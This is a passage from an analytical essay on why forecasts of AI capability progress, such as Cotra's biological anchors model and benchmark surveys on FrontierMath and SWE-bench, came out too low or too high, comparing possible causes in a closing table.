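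The misses on MATH and FrontierMath were about three quarters of the lead time. Even a forecaster who ignored the acceleration should have done better, at least on the index. The caution Todd describes therefore explains part of the errors in 2025 but not the largest ones. It also can't explain the misses of 2021 and 2022, which came before the acceleration.

### The input that Cotra's model got wrong

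Some forecasters predict the inputs to AI, such as computing power, instead of extrapolating its test scores. The most influential attempt was Ajeya Cotra's *biological anchors* model of 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, then calculated when developers would have that much. Her estimate was a weighted average of several comparisons with biology. One assumed that the AI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain, and another counted the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution.

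For the second part, Cotra forecast the growth of *effective computing power*, the amount of computing a developer can afford multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it. If better algorithms let a model reach the same ability with half as much computing, effective computing power doubles even if the developer buys no new chips.

Cotra's Bio Anchors model gave a median date in the 2050s for human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how the analyst John Crox compared the inputs to a 2023 version of the model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's later measurements. Most of the criticism applies to Cotra's version too. Both models projected that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

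Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about 3 times as efficient each year. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Part of the remaining error arose because she did not account for developers running each training process for longer.

A small difference in yearly growth has a large effect over many years. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times as much effective computing power as the best system of 2020 had.

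| Yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|
| 3.6 times (forecast) | 22 |
| 8.3 times (only the algorithms corrected) | 13 |
| 10.7 times (measured) | 12 |

Cotra's own calculation was more detailed than this and gave later dates. But Crox's corrections had a similar effect on Davidson's version, moving its date from 2043 to 2030. Human-level AI in this sense has not arrived, so we can check how accurate the inputs were, but we can't yet check the dates.

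Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component of her model. She relied mainly on one study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computing needed to match the first model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed a slower rate for human-level AI because researchers could not yet work on it directly, as they can on a narrow test.

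Using the study's figure unchanged would still have been too pessimistic, because the study tracked an easy task and Cotra was forecasting progress on the hardest ones. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which the measured rate of progress varied about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Progress is faster on hard tasks because researchers still have many improvements to find, whereas they have already found most of those for easy tasks.

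One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's forecast in advance. If she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. Scott Alexander replied that she had almost no other evidence to choose from. The reader answered that when she moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, she made around five changes to the model, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in other ways. The reader did not accuse her of deception and conceded that the theory is worryingly hard to disprove.

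An estimate of algorithmic progress can be wrong in either direction, unlike a cost floor in an energy model. This case shows how one bad input can spoil a long forecast, but a single model can't show that forecasters generally underestimate inputs. Todd's March 2025 forecast is a partial counterexample. He predicted that all four main sources of AI progress would keep working until 2028, and so far they have, but capabilities have still grown faster than he expected.

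### Methods that no trend contained

Forecasters can't predict a particular invention by extending a trend line, but their forecast will be too low only if a new method raises scores more than new methods usually do. A long trend already includes the effects of earlier inventions, and developers may need new ones just to keep up the pace.

Reasoning models seem to have made forecasts come out too low. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability, fitting each curve to earlier data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of the measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Curves that bend upwards did almost as well, so the exact pace is uncertain. Developers also changed several things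 at about the same time, including how much computing power models use while answering and how much they train by trial and error, so the cause can't be isolated from this analysis.

According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and writes about AI, more than two thirds of the sudden improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. Developers could not do that again without many more chips. This made the improvement easy to misread, and analysts came to expect slower progress after the first gains.

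The expected slowdown did not happen, though their argument for it was sensible. On Epoch AI's index, the best reasoning model scored 136.6 in September 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026. The second gain was almost as large as the first and took slightly less time.

Forecasts for MATH were too low partly because of new methods. Minerva used step-by-step solutions and a vote among many attempted answers. One reader recalls that when the Hypermind crowd made its forecasts, the only published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without either technique.

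Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more general argument of this kind against Cotra's biological anchors model. He reasoned that if current methods would take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. A forecast that considers only one route to a milestone can give too late a date, because a second route can bring the date forward but can't push it back. Astral Codex Ten judges that he was right to expect earlier dates, but that no new approach of the kind he had in mind has appeared. The existing approach improved faster than Cotra expected.

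If new methods are the main cause, errors should come in bursts, affect many benchmarks at once and be made even by people who expect fast progress. The AI Digest forecasts for FrontierMath fit this well, because they were too low before OpenAI announced o3, one of the early reasoning models, and too high afterwards. A new method can therefore also lead people to overestimate scores once they have seen it.

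### Training towards the test

Once a benchmark becomes well known, AI companies want to do well on it. They can collect similar problems, train models on them, and choose the version that scores best. A forecaster who looks only at general progress will then predict a score that is too low. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents pointed out that Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first when it announced a new model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it.

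Ho and colleagues found weak evidence of specialisation by comparing each model's scores with those predicted from its overall capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models with images, several Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Developers may have targeted particular benchmarks, or may just have wanted models that were good at coding or interpreting images.

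Epoch AI's fourth measure is based on WeirdML, a set of programming tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on these tasks did not appear to speed up, perhaps because companies had not trained models for such conditions. But the analysis could easily have missed a change, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The AI Digest forecasts do not fit this explanation well. If people overlook how hard companies work on famous benchmarks, their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified should have been too low, but that was the one benchmark where they were clearly too high. They underestimated scores most on Cybench, where many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores. Respondents knew that companies train towards benchmarks, but they seem to have misjudged which scores this would raise.

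The 2025 panel fits this explanation better, since some of its members doubted that companies cared about mathematics. The robust version of CIFAR-10, the one benchmark where the Hypermind crowd's forecast was too high, may also fit. Resistance to altered images brought companies little publicity, so they may have had less reason to work on it.

### What is hard for people

Forecasters often judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people. They expect AI to take longer to solve a problem that most mathematicians can't solve than to fold a shirt. This makes their forecasts too low for exams and mathematics, and too high for tasks that nearly everyone can do. The researchers Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 made both errors, as their date for folding laundry was too early and their date for the Putnam contest was decades too late. The weak correlation Alexander found between the expected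 and actual order of milestones also supports this explanation.

Forecasts can also come out too low when people assume that AI must do a task the way they would. The tasks in OSWorld take place on a computer screen, and Epoch AI reports that respondents with low forecasts thought AI would have to be good at interpreting images, a known weakness of language models. But a model can do much of the benchmark with typed commands, without using the screen. Respondents with high forecasts had treated the tasks as engineering problems that researchers would solve with enough time and effort.

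FrontierMath also allows shortcuts, because it checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes guess from an informal argument. Such guesses raise scores without showing the understanding that a mathematician making a forecast might have in mind if they expect a difficult problem to require a full proof.

This cause explains which tasks surprised people better than it explains when they were surprised. How hard mathematics is for people compared with laundry did not change between 2016 and 2022, yet the researchers' Putnam forecast became far more accurate, so they must have learned something about machines.

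### Narrow ranges and slow comparisons

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Carlini wanted people to write down their expectations because they may otherwise never notice that they were too sure. He finds that many people have very confident opinions about the future of AI, and thinks they would have been equally confident five years earlier. People also find it hard to remember what they used to consider impossible, or what they expected AI to solve easily.

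Forecasters' ranges have often been too narrow. In one review of 16 questions about AI, the forecasters were badly overconfident. Only two outcomes fell between their 25th and 75th percentiles, when about eight should have. Their errors did not lean in either direction, since half of the 16 outcomes showed slower progress than expected and half showed faster or less safe progress.

This did not happen in the AI Digest survey, where the 80% ranges were about the right width on benchmarks overall. The share of ranges that contained the result varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The respondents who chose to give ranges may have been more careful than the rest.

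Cotra's model had a related problem. It treated the growth of algorithmic efficiency as one fixed number, although that was the input she knew least about. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single values for such inputs instead of ranges that could change over time. The model gave human-level AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that is now the typical median forecast.

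Forecasters often start from a *base rate*, meaning how often or how fast something has happened in comparable cases. If most of those cases come from slower fields, the forecast for AI will be too low. This can also happen with cases from within AI, as when Cotra based her rate on image recognition, a task where most of the easy improvements were gone. Overconfidence makes a forecaster more surprised by a miss, but it doesn't determine whether the forecast is too high or too low.

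Relying on slow base rates should affect generalists' forecasts more than specialists'. Results on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament fit that prediction, but the superforecasters' forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were too high, so they did not rely on slow base rates everywhere. The two groups also made similar forecasts on FrontierMath in 2025.

### Promises and reputations

Some pressures lead people to expect too much. A company leader who predicts rapid progress may attract investors, customers and staff, and a commentator may attract readers. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a failed prediction by an account on X that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Such predictions also tend to ignore the steps between doing well on a test and changing how a job is done.

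These incentives explain the errors of company leaders better than those of contest participants, who earned money or standing by being accurate. They also don't make everyone optimistic. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthrough in mathematics, according to Todd. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Researchers who fear such a dismissal may prefer a date that sounds more moderate.

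### A ceiling below 100%

A benchmark with wrong answers in its key has a maximum score below 100%, because even a perfect system will be marked wrong on those questions. Forecasters who don't know about the mistakes will expect scores that no system can reach. RE-Bench doesn't have wrong answers in a key, but its scores do have a limit, which Epoch AI estimated at 1.82 from the limits given in the survey. Some respondents forecast higher scores than that, apparently because they had not considered the limit.

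Separate analyses estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. That would limit scores to between 90% and 95%, well above the 81% that AI reached in 2025, so faulty problems explain little of that overestimate.

FrontierMath had a much lower ceiling. Epoch AI says 43% of the questions in the original version's main set had errors. If a system fails all of those, it can score at most 57%, and the 40.7% result at the end of 2025 then means that AI solved about 71% of the sound questions.

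The AI Digest respondents, whose median forecast of 40% was close to the reported score, did not know that more than two fifths of the benchmark's questions were faulty. If they were forecasting for a sound benchmark, they underestimated AI, and the faulty questions happened to cancel their error. An Epoch AI employee had thought a score of about 75% was reasonable, because roughly three quarters of the questions were at undergraduate or graduate level. He later counted this as an error, but it was close to the score on the sound questions.

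It also makes the 2025 panel's miss harder to interpret. A score of 94% was almost certainly impossible on the old version, so the September 2026 record must come from Epoch AI's later corrected version. Part of the apparent rise from 40% to 94% therefore came from correcting the benchmark. On the old version, the experts' forecast of 55% for the end of 2027 would have been close to the maximum and might have been about right.

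The experts' starting point was also misleading, because the 19% record they saw was equivalent to about 33% of the sound questions. Their forecast of 31% for the end of 2025 was still too low, since AI scored 40.7% on the same version of the test. But the misleading starting point makes their error on later dates harder to measure, and it weakens FrontierMath as evidence that experts greatly underestimated AI progress.

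### How the causes fit the record

The table lists each cause alongside the forecasts that were too low, the AI Digest benchmark forecasts that came close in 2025, and the forecasts that were too high.

| Cause | Low forecasts | Near-hits of 2025 | Overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through an S-curve | Fits some of Todd's, but not the crowd's on MATH | Many respondents allowed for the curve | Possible when a benchmark is halfway up |
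| Expecting the older trend | Fits part of the error in 2025, but not 2021–22 | One year left little time for the gap to grow | Does not fit |
| Underestimating inputs | Fits the biological anchors model | Mattered little over one year | Does not fit |
| New methods | Fits MATH, and FrontierMath before o3 | Many respondents had seen o3 | Fits FrontierMath after o3 |
| Training towards benchmarks | Fits some of the panel | Respondents expected it | May fit robust CIFAR-10 |
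| Judging by human difficulty | Fits the Putnam and theorems | Fits the small miss on OSWorld | Fits laundry |
| Narrow ranges | Explains the surprise, not the direction | Most ranges were wide enough | Explains the surprise, not the direction |
| Slow base rates | Fits superforecasters in 2022 | No clear effect | Does not fit hydrogen or carbon capture |
| Incentives to promise | Does not fit | Respondents had little to sell | Fits company leaders |
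| Neglect of deployment | Does not fit | Benchmarks need no deployment | Fits driverless taxis and radiology |
| Benchmark ceilings | Makes the panel's later miss look larger | May explain the close result on FrontierMath | Fits RE-Bench forecasts above the maximum |
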